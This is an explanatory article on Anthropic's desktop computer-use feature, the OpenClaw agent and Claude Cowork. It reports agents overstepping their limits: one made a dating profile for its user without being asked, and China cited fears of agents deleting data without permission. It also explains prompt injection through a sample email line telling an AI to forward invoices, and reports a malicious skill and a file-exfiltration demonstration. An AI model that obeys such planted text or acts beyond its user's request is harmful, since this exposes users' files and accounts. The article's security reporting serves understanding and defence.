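# Anthropic's March 2026 desktop computer-use release and the OpenClaw agent

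## Background: AI models that operate a computer

On 23 March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, released a feature that lets Claude use the mouse, keyboard and screen of a subscriber's Mac. Many news outlets presented it as an answer to OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source program that carries out tasks on its user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Claude can now use your computer to finish tasks* said Anthropic wanted an agent to "rival the viral OpenClaw". On the day of the release, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) counted Anthropic among several firms "fast-tracking autonomous bots" because of OpenClaw's popularity.

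In October 2024, about a year before OpenClaw existed, Anthropic first offered developers the computer-use ability behind the March 2026 release.

### Three ways for an agent to act

A language model takes in text and images and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or press a button on its own. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps by using tools. To work as an agent, a model needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its actions in a loop. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model. OpenClaw is a harness that users connect to a model from Anthropic or another company. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a harness around Anthropic's own models.

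Suppose an agent has to move a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday. If it has a connector, a direct software link to the calendar service, the harness sends one structured request with the meeting's identifier and the new time, and the service confirms in text. This is quick and leaves little room for error, but someone has to build the connector first. Almost every organisation has specialised software that predates such links, as Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* points out, and until recently an AI model could use that software only if someone built a connector for it.

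The model can also write a command for the computer's command line, or a short program, which the harness runs. If the calendar is a file on the disk, the model can edit the file. It can rename a thousand photographs with a one-line command. These commands and programs can do anything the user's account has permission to do, including deleting files.

The remaining route is the screen. In "computer use", the model reads screenshots and specifies clicks and keystrokes, which the harness carries out. This works with nearly any program a person can operate, including a twenty-year-old accounting package that an agent can't control any other way. But to move the meeting, the agent has to open the calendar, find the entry, click on it, change the date, save, and check the screen again to see whether the date changed.

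Agents usually combine these methods. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude tries connectors first in the March 2026 release and uses the screen when none is available, because screen work is slower. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) called direct control "a fallback, not the default".

### The computer-use loop

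The developer documentation, Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, takes as its example a user who wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. The work goes round like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, with a list of the actions on offer: take a screenshot, click, drag, scroll, type, press a key, wait and so on.
2. The model asks for a screenshot. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture.
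3. From the picture the model chooses an action, here opening the web browser, and replies with the action and a place: left click at (512, 742), meaning 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top.
4. The harness moves the real cursor to that point and clicks.
5. The harness sends a new screenshot. The model judges from it whether the click worked and what to do next.

The last three steps repeat until the model replies with only text or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

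Much depends on the coordinates. In Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company called it critical to train Claude to count pixels accurately, and Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives the reason: when clicks miss, forms stay empty and the rest of the task fails with them. Some of the misses come from the harness. Models accept pictures only up to a certain size, so the harness has to shrink a large screenshot first. The documentation's sample code multiplies both sides by

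s = min(1, 1568 / L, √(1,150,000 / (w × h)))

where w and h are the screen's width and height in pixels and L is the longer of the two. For a laptop screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, s is about 0.88, and the model sees a picture of 1330 by 864. Its coordinates refer to that picture, so the harness must divide them by s before it clicks. A harness that skips the division puts every click too far up and to the left, by about 180 pixels at the right-hand edge of the screen. That is easily enough to miss a button.

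The loop is slow because a single click involves a screen capture, an upload, a pass through a large model and a pause while the program on the screen responds. Each screenshot also adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's input), and a long task can require dozens of screenshots. Anthropic still warns that the delay may be too long compared with a person using the computer, and recommends the tool for background work where speed hardly matters. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* describes one remedy, which came after the March release. An updated developer tool lets the model request several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, where earlier versions needed a separate call to the model for each.

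The model sees the screen only through a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it misses any notification that appears and disappears between them. It can also continue as if a click had worked when it had not, so the documentation advises developers to tell the model to take a screenshot after every step and check the result.

### Prompt injection

A model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text and images, and it has to work out which words are instructions from the user. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a page, message or file that the agent mistakes for its user's instructions. For example, an email might contain a line in small grey type telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. A chatbot that can only answer questions would give its user an odd summary if it followed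 that line, but an agent with access to the mailbox can send the invoices before anyone checks.

Computer use increases the risk from prompt injection because everything on the screen is input, including advertisements and text inside images, and the agent may be working in accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic trains its models to resist these attacks and runs classifiers, programs that scan each screenshot for suspicious instructions and prompt the model to check where they came from. Anthropic still acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content, against the user's wishes.

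Anthropic therefore advised developers to limit what a fooled agent could reach. In September 2025 its *Computer use* recommended running the agent in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps what runs in it away from the user's own files and programs) or a similar isolated environment. It also told developers to withhold login details, restrict the agent to an approved list of websites and have a person confirm decisions with real consequences. Isolation is practical for a developer with a spare virtual machine, but it conflicts with the purpose of OpenClaw and Anthropic's March 2026 feature, which is to work with the user's own files and accounts. Anthropic's feature uses permission requests and blocked apps instead of an isolated machine.

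### From the developer release to browser control

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public test on 22 October 2024, together with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and suggested starting with low-risk tasks, because the model still had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. Ordinary subscribers could not simply switch it on. The programmer Simon Willison noted the same day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), that Anthropic supplied no machine for the model to work on, so developers had to provide the computer and send the screenshots themselves.

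Anthropic reported that while its staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long-running screen recording, losing all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task and began looking through photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic had trained Claude to use a computer with only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and no internet access. The company said it was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

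In the same post, Anthropic explained that it released computer use in such a rough state because it judged it better to face the safety problems while its models were still fairly weak than to add the ability for the first time to a much more dangerous model. It also expected computer use to become much easier to set up for people with less programming experience. This forecast didn't commit the company to a product or date, but it points towards the kind of feature that appeared in March 2026, and Anthropic made it before OpenClaw existed.

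During 2025 the developer tool gained dedicated actions for scrolling, dragging and double-clicking. In August Anthropic began a limited trial of a Chrome extension that let Claude read pages, click and fill in forms in the user's browser. According to *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a sceptical essay by the startup Steelman Labs, every major AI laboratory shipped a computer-use prototype in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic therefore had competitors in screen control well before OpenClaw became one.

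### OSWorld and Anthropic's scores

The usual benchmark for computer use is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 test tasks for a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with everyday programs such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice office suite. Each task starts from a prepared state, often with files already open. At the end, a script checks the result, and any route to the correct end state counts. For example, if the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the script checks whether they are gone. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so.

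Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.36% of them, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best model completed 12.24%, working from a text description of the screen's contents. With screenshots alone, the best score was 5.80%, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, scored 2.42%. Models generally did better where they could type commands than where they had to click. GPT-4o, given both a screenshot and a text description, completed 41.67% of the operating-system tasks but only 6.16% of the office ones. The operating-system figure rests on very few tasks, about two dozen judging by the increments between scores, but Xie and colleagues saw the same tendency across models. This tendency is consistent with the preference for connectors and commands in later products.

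Anthropic's scores rose quickly from there. Most of the scores below come from Anthropic's October 2024 launch post and its *System Card* (2026), the test report for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two from the first half of 2025 come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 matches flagship AI performance at one-fifth the cost*.

| Model | Date | Score | Version of the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
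| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 14.9% | OSWorld | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 28.0% | OSWorld | VentureBeat |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mid-2025 | 42.2% | OSWorld | VentureBeat |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | autumn 2025 | 61.4% | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 66.3% | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.7% | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic |
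| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.5% | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic |

The scores in this column are not fully comparable because the benchmark and the step limit both changed. OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025, is a revised version of the benchmark with better tasks and grading, and Anthropic has used it since Sonnet 4.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 14.9% to 22.0% when it was allowed more steps. The 2026 runs allowed up to 100 steps per task, while Xie and colleagues allowed 15. These changes explain some of the fivefold rise, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, since the last four rows use the same version and still climb by 11 points within about five months.

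By February 2026, Claude was level with the students' average, though the test had changed since they took it. Claude still failed more than one task in four. The tasks typically take a person a couple of minutes, and they ran on a clean Linux machine rather than a cluttered personal Mac. By September 2026, developers were reporting scores on a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

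When Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, Anthropic had been offering computer use to developers for about a year, and Sonnet 4.5 could complete three in five of the benchmark's tasks. But ordinary subscribers still couldn't let Claude operate their own desktop without first building a harness.

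## November 2025 to March 2026: how OpenClaw works and why it spread

OpenClaw began as a tool for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages from the command line. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded and later left the document-software company PSPDFKit, published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. Within four weeks he was calling it a personal AI assistant, and by late January it was one of the most talked-about programs in the industry.

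### The gateway and the model

OpenClaw is a harness, so it doesn't include a language model. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously in the background on the user's laptop, a spare computer at home or a rented server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one Gateway per machine maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The user sees the agent as another contact in a chat app. If the Gateway crashes, the operating system can restart it automatically.

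Other devices can connect to the Gateway too. A paired phone can give the agent access to its camera and location. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach the Gateway, and a device elsewhere needs the owner's approval before it can connect.

The user chooses the model. Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese DeepSeek models all work, and in late January Steinberger added support for Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. In his announcement on OpenClaw's blog, he promised "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." The files do stay on the user's own disk, but freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that OpenClaw sends the model provider everything it has assembled for each request. If the user picked Claude, Anthropic received whatever passages of their notes and mail the agent was working on. Running a model on the user's own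 computer avoids this, but such models are usually small, and OpenClaw's developers advise against small models for agents with tools because they are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Memory, skills and self-started work

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so OpenClaw writes its memory to plain text files. According to the mid-March version of OpenClaw's *Memory*, the agent keeps a daily log and, optionally, a file called MEMORY.md for lasting facts. At the start of a session, it reads the logs for that day and the day before. When a long conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important and then condenses the older part. The owner can correct these files in any text editor. But if an attacker gets a false instruction into MEMORY.md, the agent will read it again in later sessions.

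Skills teach the agent particular jobs. Each one is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description and continues with instructions, such as how to create an image with a certain command-line program. OpenClaw comes with a set of skills, and users can add their own or install other people's from ClawHub, the project's public registry, with a single command. At the start of a session OpenClaw leaves out any skill whose required programs or keys are missing and gives the model a list of the rest. The list has only names, descriptions and file locations, which keeps it short. OpenClaw's *Skills* gives its length in characters as

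195 + Σ (97 + n + d + l)

where n, d and l are the lengths of each skill's name, description and location. Thirty skills with 150 characters of such text each make a list of about 7,600 characters, or roughly 1,900 tokens. That is about the cost of one or two screenshots, so an agent can have dozens of skills at hand cheaply.

OpenClaw also starts work without a message from its user. Every 30 minutes by default, it runs a "heartbeat", in which it prompts the model to read a checklist file and follow it. The sample checklist begins with a quick scan of inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word and OpenClaw discards the reply. Otherwise, OpenClaw can send an alert to the user's chat app. A separate scheduler, called cron after the Unix tool, runs jobs at exact times. OpenClaw's *Cron vs Heartbeat* recommends the heartbeat for checking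 an inbox every half hour and cron for a daily report at nine in the morning.

Heartbeats can use a lot of tokens, since each one is a full run of the agent. By April 2026 the developers estimated that a run with the full conversation history used about 100,000 tokens. At 48 runs a day, that is 4.8 million tokens, not counting the user's own requests. A run without the history uses only 2,000 to 5,000.

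The January version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) told users that their assistant could run any shell command (a command typed at the command line), read and write files, and use network services. The developers called running such an agent on one's own machine "spicy". OpenClaw can also operate a web browser, but it does much of its work through commands, which don't require a picture of the screen.

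### From a text message to a finished action

Suppose the owner is on a train and texts the agent over WhatsApp, asking it to find the plumber's invoice in the owner's downloads and send it to the owner's accountant. WhatsApp delivers the message to the Gateway on the computer at home, and the Gateway checks who sent it. By default, OpenClaw answers an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves that code. The owner's number is already on the approved list.

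The Gateway then assigns the message to a session, which is a continuing conversation with a saved history. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the next steps. OpenClaw runs one task at a time in each session so that tasks do not interfere with each other or scramble the history. It combines its own standing instructions, the list of skills, the memory files, the earlier conversation and the new message into the input for the model.

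The model responds with a request to list the downloads folder. OpenClaw runs the command and returns the list. The model then requests the text of two likely PDFs, finds the plumber's name in one of them and takes the accountant's address from the memory file. It reads the skill for sending email and requests the command that sends the invoice. OpenClaw runs that too, and the model replies that the invoice is on its way. The Gateway passes this reply to WhatsApp, and OpenClaw saves a transcript to disk.

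The owner has seen two chat messages, and between them the agent ran several commands on a computer in another town. According to the security guide as of May 2026, OpenClaw runs such commands without asking for approval in the default setup for a single trusted user. By then, a single run could last up to 48 hours. If one of those PDFs had contained a prompt injection, there would have been little protection beyond the model's own ability to recognise it.

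### The names and Anthropic's trademark complaint

Willison (2026) recovered the project's names from the history of its README, the introductory page of a code repository. The descriptions next to the names changed as well:

| Date | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | WhatsApp Relay CLI (command-line tool) |
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents |
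| 19 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | Personal AI Assistant |
| 4 January 2026 | CLAWDBOT, later Clawdbot | Personal AI Assistant |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot | Personal AI Assistant |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw | Personal AI Assistant |

OpenClaw's first release date is therefore a poor guide to when it became a competitor. In November it only relayed messages. Steinberger did not present it as a general assistant until shortly before Christmas, and few people outside programming circles had heard of it before the second half of January.

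Steinberger wrote in his announcement of 30 January that the "Clawd" in the earlier names was a pun on Claude. He liked it until Anthropic's lawyers "politely asked us to reconsider" because of the company's trademark, and he agreed to change it. He and other members of the project chose Moltbot during a brainstorm on Discord at five in the morning, as a reference to lobsters shedding their shells as they grow. But he found that the new name "never quite rolled off the tongue", and three days later he replaced it with OpenClaw, this time after a trademark search.

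The complaint, which was about the project's name, shows that Anthropic knew of the project by 27 January, eight weeks before it released its own desktop feature. It is not evidence of what Anthropic was planning to build.

### Growth and what users valued

The renamings came just as the project was becoming famous. Around the time of the first one, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents instead of people. One forum post pictured in *Agents Unleashed*, an overview of the craze, was titled "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" People soon got onto Moltbook too, including the Wired reporter Reece Rogers, so a strange post there is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone. Moltbook was still effective publicity for the project, and Steinberger reported two million visitors to the project in a single week.

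OpenClaw quickly gained stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, counted 117,532 on 30 January. By 15 February the project had 196,000, according to Willison (2026), and about 600 people had contributed code. It had 247,000 on 2 March, and soon afterwards it overtook React, a standard tool for building websites, as the most-starred software project on the site. On 19 March, two days after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang endorsed the project, OpenClaw's own page showed 323,277.

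These figures work out to about 4,900 new stars a day in the first half of February, 3,400 in the second half and 4,500 in March, so interest was not fading when Anthropic's release came out on 23 March. But a star is only a bookmark, and many people who gave one probably never installed the software. Programmers had also made 62,277 copies of the code (forks) by 19 March, though a fork does not prove regular use either.

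People mostly gave their agents ordinary jobs. *Agents Unleashed* mentions managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders. Freelancers and small businesses used OpenClaw to research possible customers and keep their records up to date. Chatbots with connectors could already do some of this. UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* attributes OpenClaw's appeal to its ability to follow standing instructions, run without being prompted and take real actions for its user.

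In February, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was setting up an agent of this kind. He was still unsure what his setup would look like, but he called such agents "Claws" and described them as "an awesome, exciting new layer of the AI stack". Willison (2026) thought "Claws" was becoming the name for a category of agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps, and can both follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. That definition doesn't include screen control. Karpathy and Willison singled out an assistant that is always on and that its owner can reach from a phone.

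Users also valued control. They could read the code, change it and switch to another company's model without losing their memory files or skills. The journalist Casey Newton, who reviewed OpenClaw for the newsletter Platformer, counted its flexibility and open-source licence among its strengths but judged it too complex and risky for casual users.

### The early security record

Some owners left their installations exposed to the internet, which is easy to do by accident. An owner who wants to reach a Gateway on a rented server may set it to accept outside connections. If it has no password, any stranger who finds it can give orders to an agent that runs commands. A less obvious mistake involves a reverse proxy, a program that receives connections from the internet and passes them on. These connections can appear to come from the Gateway's own machine, and OpenClaw approves local connections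 automatically. By May 2026 the Gateway checked for the marks that a proxy leaves on a connection and refused to treat the connection as local unless the owner had listed that proxy as trusted.

Moltbook had a similar problem on its own servers. On 1 February, 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

Skills gave attackers another way in. In late January, Cisco's AI security researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data to an outside party and used prompt injection without the user's knowledge. They concluded that the skill registry did too little to keep malicious submissions out. Testing one skill doesn't show how common malicious skills were, but it does show that a text file can be as dangerous as a program when the agent reading it can run commands. OpenClaw's developers advised users in their documentation to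 treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before use.

In other cases, no attacker was involved. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his agent to explore what it could do and connected it to sites for agents. He later discovered that, without being asked, it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) also mentions a user whose agent had gone rogue on iMessage.

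One of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned on Discord that for anyone who doesn't understand how to run a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". On 30 January, Willison (2026) called it his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster" in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a series of successful flights with a known fault, and the comparison fits OpenClaw because thousands of people were running it without visible harm. In February, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella likened OpenClaw to a virus.

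In March the Chinese authorities moved to keep OpenClaw off the office computers of government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. They were concerned about leaks and about agents deleting data without permission. At the same time, local governments in several of China's technology centres announced support for businesses built on OpenClaw.

Steinberger and the other developers responded with 34 security-related changes in the 30 January release, and Steinberger thanked the researchers who had reported problems. He also told users that prompt injection remained an unsolved problem for the whole industry. The project's security guide contained equally frank warnings in January, and in May it still stated that no setup is "perfectly secure".

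### Demand for a safer and simpler version

A careful owner could make OpenClaw much safer, but mainly by switching off the features that made it useful. The strict starting configuration in the May version of the security guide blocks the tools for running commands, handling files and scheduling work, which the owner can then turn back on one at a time. With that configuration, the agent could not have fetched the plumber's invoice. A sandbox (an isolated space for running commands) offered a better compromise, but it was optional and the owner had to set it up. These changes meant editing a configuration file full of terms such as "loopback" and "allowlist".

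A programmer could set up OpenClaw in an evening. People who couldn't program had seen an assistant that could clear their inbox while they slept, but one of its maintainers was telling them not to use it. Willison found the rate of adoption incredible given the "friction involved in setting it up", which suggests that many more people might have tried an easier version.

Businesses quickly began promoting products based on OpenClaw. AI.com, whose founder Kris Marszalek had paid $70 million for the web address, ran a commercial during the Super Bowl in February. Marszalek described the product as an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" that required no technical skills. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, since visitors could do nothing except reserve a user name. In China, Tencent and Z.ai announced their own services based on OpenClaw, whose licence allows anyone to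 build on it.

Steinberger had the same aim. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI, having turned down an offer from Meta. In a post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that his next mission was "to build an agent that even my mum can use". He thought this would take a much broader change, more work on safety and access to the newest models. OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source. Steinberger noted in a passage reproduced in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* that OpenAI was already sponsoring the project. The company had also promised to let him spend time on it.

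OpenAI hired Steinberger, who had written the software, but did not gain exclusive rights to the code, which anyone may copy and sell. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Steinberger would lead work on "the next generation of personal agents" and that he expected this to become central to OpenAI's products soon. So five weeks before Anthropic's desktop release, its largest competitor had publicly committed to building this kind of agent for non-programmers.

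## December 2025 to March 2026: Anthropic's steps towards a desktop agent

When OpenAI made that commitment, Anthropic was already selling Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for non-programmers that works on files on the subscriber's own computer. Cowork came out on 12 January 2026. Over the next ten weeks, Anthropic added scheduled work and control from a phone, and bought Vercept, a startup whose product operated a computer screen. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The Vercept date is from Anthropic's announcement of the purchase, and the Channels dates are from Claude Code's version history and an Anthropic engineer's post.

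| Date | Step | First available to |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Scheduled tasks in the Chrome extension | Max subscribers |
| 12 January 2026 | Claude Cowork on the Mac | Max subscribers |
| 16 January 2026 | Cowork on the cheaper Pro plan | Pro subscribers |
| 25 February 2026 | Scheduled tasks in Cowork | All paid plans |
| 25 February 2026 | Purchase of Vercept | Not a product release |
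| 17 March 2026 | Dispatch | Max subscribers, then Pro |
| 19–20 March 2026 | Claude Code Channels | Claude Code users |
| 23 March 2026 | Computer use on the Mac | Pro and Max subscribers |

### From Claude Code to Cowork

Claude Code began as a tool for the terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, but people soon used it for other work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a post quoted by the newsletter writer Zieminski that people had used it to research holidays, make slide presentations, cancel subscriptions and retrieve wedding photos from hard drives.

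Felix Rieseberg, who leads engineering for Cowork, explained on the MAD Podcast in April 2026 why Anthropic made a separate product. According to the edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*, he became convinced of the need for one over the December 2025 holidays, when he saw people who weren't programmers taking up Claude Code, with newsletters and tutorials telling them where to find the terminal. He reasoned that if people were "crawling over glass" to use a tool that wasn't meant for them, there was demand for a tool designed for non-programmers.

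Cherny then told Rieseberg to ship something by Friday. Rieseberg negotiated an extension to Monday, which fits the release date of Monday 12 January.

### The ten-day build

Cowork became famous for being built in ten days. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* reported that Rieseberg put the time at about a week and a half and that Cherny said Claude Code had written "pretty much" all of the code. Rieseberg still stands by the ten days. His team met ten days before the release, around 2 January, to decide what the product should be, and then worked quickly to build it.

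But he has repeatedly said that they did not start from nothing. In the March 2026 Latent Space podcast interview *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, he said people at Anthropic had been making prototypes of this kind for "easily a year and a half". Cowork combined their best parts.

One of these prototypes must have been built before Anthropic released skills in October 2025, and so before Steinberger published his WhatsApp tool in late November. Rieseberg's colleague Barry had built an agent inside the desktop app for people who didn't want to write code, and Rieseberg said it looked a lot like Cowork. To connect it to Anthropic's data warehouse, the team wrote Claude a text file explaining where the data was and how to request it, instead of building a special tool. This worked so well that they turned the method into skills.

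Cowork kept Claude Code as its harness and added a virtual machine, a friendlier interface and different standing instructions. The instructions tell Claude to plan its work and ask the user questions, because people give Cowork longer and vaguer jobs than they give Claude Code. Rieseberg didn't want Claude to work for four hours and produce the wrong thing. The plan appears as a list that the user can edit while Claude works.

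At launch, only subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could use Claude Cowork (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Willison tried it the same day on a folder of unfinished blog posts (Willison, 2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*). He asked which recent drafts he had not yet published and which were closest to ready. Claude found 46 drafts, ran 44 searches of his website and recommended three drafts. One had already appeared in a software manual that the searches didn't cover, but Willison was pleased with the answer. He thought the product differed little from Claude Code apart from a "less intimidating" interface and a sandbox that the user didn't have to set up.

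### The virtual machine

Cowork's virtual machine is a small Linux system that runs in the background on the user's computer. The desktop app starts it with virtualization software from Apple or Microsoft and gives it access to a folder the user chooses. Willison noticed this setup when Claude searched for his drafts under a path beginning with "/sessions", which is not where a Mac keeps them.

At launch, Claude Code ran inside the virtual machine and could reach only the folders and internet addresses that the user or the default settings allowed. A destructive command could damage only the virtual machine and the shared folders. According to Willison, the security firm Prompt Armor showed two days after the launch that a prompt injection could still send out files in those folders through an approved address.

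The virtual machine also lets Claude install whatever tools it needs without changing the user's own setup. Many jobs are easiest to do by writing a short program, but an ordinary office computer doesn't have Python or the other tools needed to run one, and the employer may forbid installing them. Rieseberg compared a model without a computer to a programmer whose employer sends code by email and expects code back the same way.

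In early March 2026, some users of the forum Hacker News complained about the virtual machine. Rieseberg, who introduced himself as "Felix from Anthropic", defended it. He argued that it gives Claude a place to write software, sets firm limits on what Claude can reach, and protects people who can't judge whether a command is safe. He said that even those who can judge often suffer from "approval fatigue" and soon click yes without reading if they have to approve every command.

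In the Latent Space interview, he gave the example of a lawyer whom Claude asks for permission to install Homebrew, a tool programmers use to install software on a Mac. The lawyer has no good way to answer. Rieseberg thought the AI industry had to offer something better than an agent that is "super safe as long as it doesn't do anything". He didn't expect any one safeguard to be perfect and preferred to layer several, so that one might catch what another missed. He also didn't reject all approvals. According to TechRadar's *Good new for forgetful workers*, Cowork asks for explicit permission before significant actions such as deleting files.

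His argument applies only to tasks that Claude can do inside the virtual machine. Rieseberg acknowledged that the only way to make computer use really safe on the user's own machine is probably to approve every action. When Anthropic released that feature, it warned users that computer use runs outside the virtual machine. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* quotes the warning.

The virtual machine also takes up disk space. One Hacker News user clicked the Cowork button by accident, never used the product, and found a huge file on the disk a week later. Others measured the file at about 10 gigabytes. Rieseberg said macOS overstates the size because much of the file is empty space, but he accepted that a virtual machine starts more slowly than a program running directly on the computer. Anthropic has since moved part of Cowork out of the virtual machine. Its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture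 overview* says that the conversation and ordinary file access now run on the user's own system under a set of permissions, and that only commands and code that Claude writes run in the virtual machine.

Willison objected instead to Anthropic's advice that Cowork users watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". He thought it unfair to expect this of people who don't program. A lawyer who can't judge a request to install Homebrew is unlikely to recognise a prompt injection either.

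### Scheduled tasks

On 25 February Anthropic let Cowork users schedule tasks. The user describes a job and how often to do it. At each set time Cowork starts a new session with that description as the prompt, using the same connectors and skills as any other task. The Decoder's *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks* gave a morning briefing, a weekly spreadsheet update and a Friday presentation as examples.

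At launch, Cowork's scheduled tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the Claude app was open. If the laptop was shut when a 7 a.m. briefing was due, Cowork ran the briefing after the user had opened the laptop and the app. Anthropic later moved scheduled tasks to its own servers by default, and its *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* explains that only tasks tied to the user's computer still need it to be on.

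Rieseberg has Cowork check his calendar every morning for clashing meetings. He has told it which meetings it may try to move, and these don't include any called by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In April Rieseberg played down the technology behind scheduled tasks, since running a program at a set time is nothing new. He valued the tasks because people learn from them that they don't have to watch Claude work. He was also glad that "clean up my desktop" had been the most popular early use of Cowork, because this dull job gets people used to handing work over.

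From 24 November 2025, Anthropic's Chrome extension could repeat browser tasks on a schedule. By coincidence, Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw the same day.

### The purchase of Vercept

Also on 25 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had bought Vercept to improve Claude's computer use. Vercept was a Seattle company founded in 2024, and its main product was Vy, a desktop agent that read the screen from screenshots and operated programs designed for people without a connector. The Decoder's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to give Claude sharper eyes* reported that Anthropic did not disclose the price.

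Anthropic wanted Vercept's team more than its product, Vy. Vercept's nine employees, including co-founders Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick, were to join Anthropic and shut down Vy within 30 days, according to Hyperight's *Anthropic Acquires Vercept to Enhance Claude’s “Computer Use”*. Anthropic praised the founders' years of work on getting AI to perceive and operate ordinary software. It said computer use would let Claude solve problems that code alone could not, and pointed to Claude's recent rise in OSWorld scores. The announcement did not mention a feature for ordinary subscribers.

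That feature came out 26 days later. Matt Turck, the host of the MAD Podcast, told Rieseberg that Anthropic had bought Vercept and "quickly released those capabilities" in Cowork and Claude Code. Rieseberg neither confirmed nor corrected this, and went on to talk about why Claude should run on the user's own computer. Anthropic had built Cowork in ten days, so the new team could have contributed something in 26 days, but Turck's remark is weak evidence that it did. The purchase is better evidence of Anthropic's interest in screen control, which must have begun before 25 February because the two companies had agreed a sale by then.

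### Rieseberg's interviews in March and April

The Latent Space interview came out about a week before the 23 March release. The hosts recalled attending a hackathon at Anthropic's office for the launch of computer use, where nobody had built anything with it. Rieseberg agreed that the early version was "barely usable". He had noticed that one of the hosts had installed another company's tool for automating a Mac, and asked whether he ever used it. The host said he hadn't found it very reliable. Rieseberg then said he didn't think Claude was far from being very effective at "using your computer", as opposed to the virtual one.

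One of the hosts pointed out that while Claude is clicking on things, its user can't do anything else with the machine. The host thought this was why people liked to put OpenClaw on a separate Mac mini. Rieseberg had once hoped to give Claude a second cursor so that it and the user could work at the same time, but he gave up on the idea because operating systems assume that only one user is working at a time. Claude could already work in the background in Chrome, but only because it stayed within that one program.

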